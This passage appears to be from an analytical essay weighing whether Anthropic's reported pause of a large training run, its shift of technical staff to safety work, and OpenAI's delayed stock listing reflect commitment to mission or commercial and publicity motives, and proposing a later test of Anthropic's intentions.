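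The timing doesn't fit this explanation well, though. Anthropic was about to ask investors for a record sum and had to deal with a president who opposed a slowdown. Basu calls Amodei a "bogeyman" for Trump's supporters. Publicity that pleases researchers and some customers can anger a government, so it wasn't obviously good for business. And a wish to freeze Anthropic's lead can't explain why Altman and Musk, who were behind on revenue, agreed so quickly. They may also have feared a catastrophe, or they may have given up nothing by agreeing.

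Anthropic's November delay is the best evidence that mission motivates developers. Anthropic had raised more money than it could quickly spend, OpenAI's best model was about as capable as Anthropic's, and no law required Anthropic to wait. Profit doesn't easily explain why a developer would slow down alone in those circumstances.

Commercial motives could still explain part of what Anthropic did. A thief who copied a model's weights would take much of Anthropic's lead, so better security protects profits as well as the public. Anthropic was also short of computers in the autumn and was paying high prices for short-term rentals, so postponing a huge training run may have freed some for paying customers. These explanations account less well for moving more than 100 technical staff away from capabilities. But Anthropic had already delayed releases because its misuse classifiers weren't good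 enough, so it may have moved the staff partly to keep safety problems from holding up products.

Parekh cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on news of the announcement, adding roughly $130 billion to the company's value. This fits the publicity explanation, because a promise of restraint that raises the share price involves little sacrifice. But Anthropic couldn't have counted on that reaction, and the shares had been volatile since the company went public. Investors may have thought that new laws would slow Anthropic's rivals, or that a careful company was less likely to suffer a ruinous accident.

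OpenAI's conduct is just as hard to interpret. Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests it was acting on its mission. But the company was also struggling to find investors at the price it wanted, which would have been reason enough to wait.

January will be a more useful test of Anthropic's motives. Suppose its safety work is behind schedule and OpenAI or Google has just released a better model. A company that mainly wanted profit would probably start training anyway, and one that mainly wanted publicity might announce that it had met its standards whether or not it had. If Anthropic waited longer and lost customers, commitment to its mission would be the most natural explanation. Its embedded evaluators could help distinguish these cases by reporting whether the company met the standards it had set beforehand,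 and whether it used the idle computers for safety research or to serve customers.
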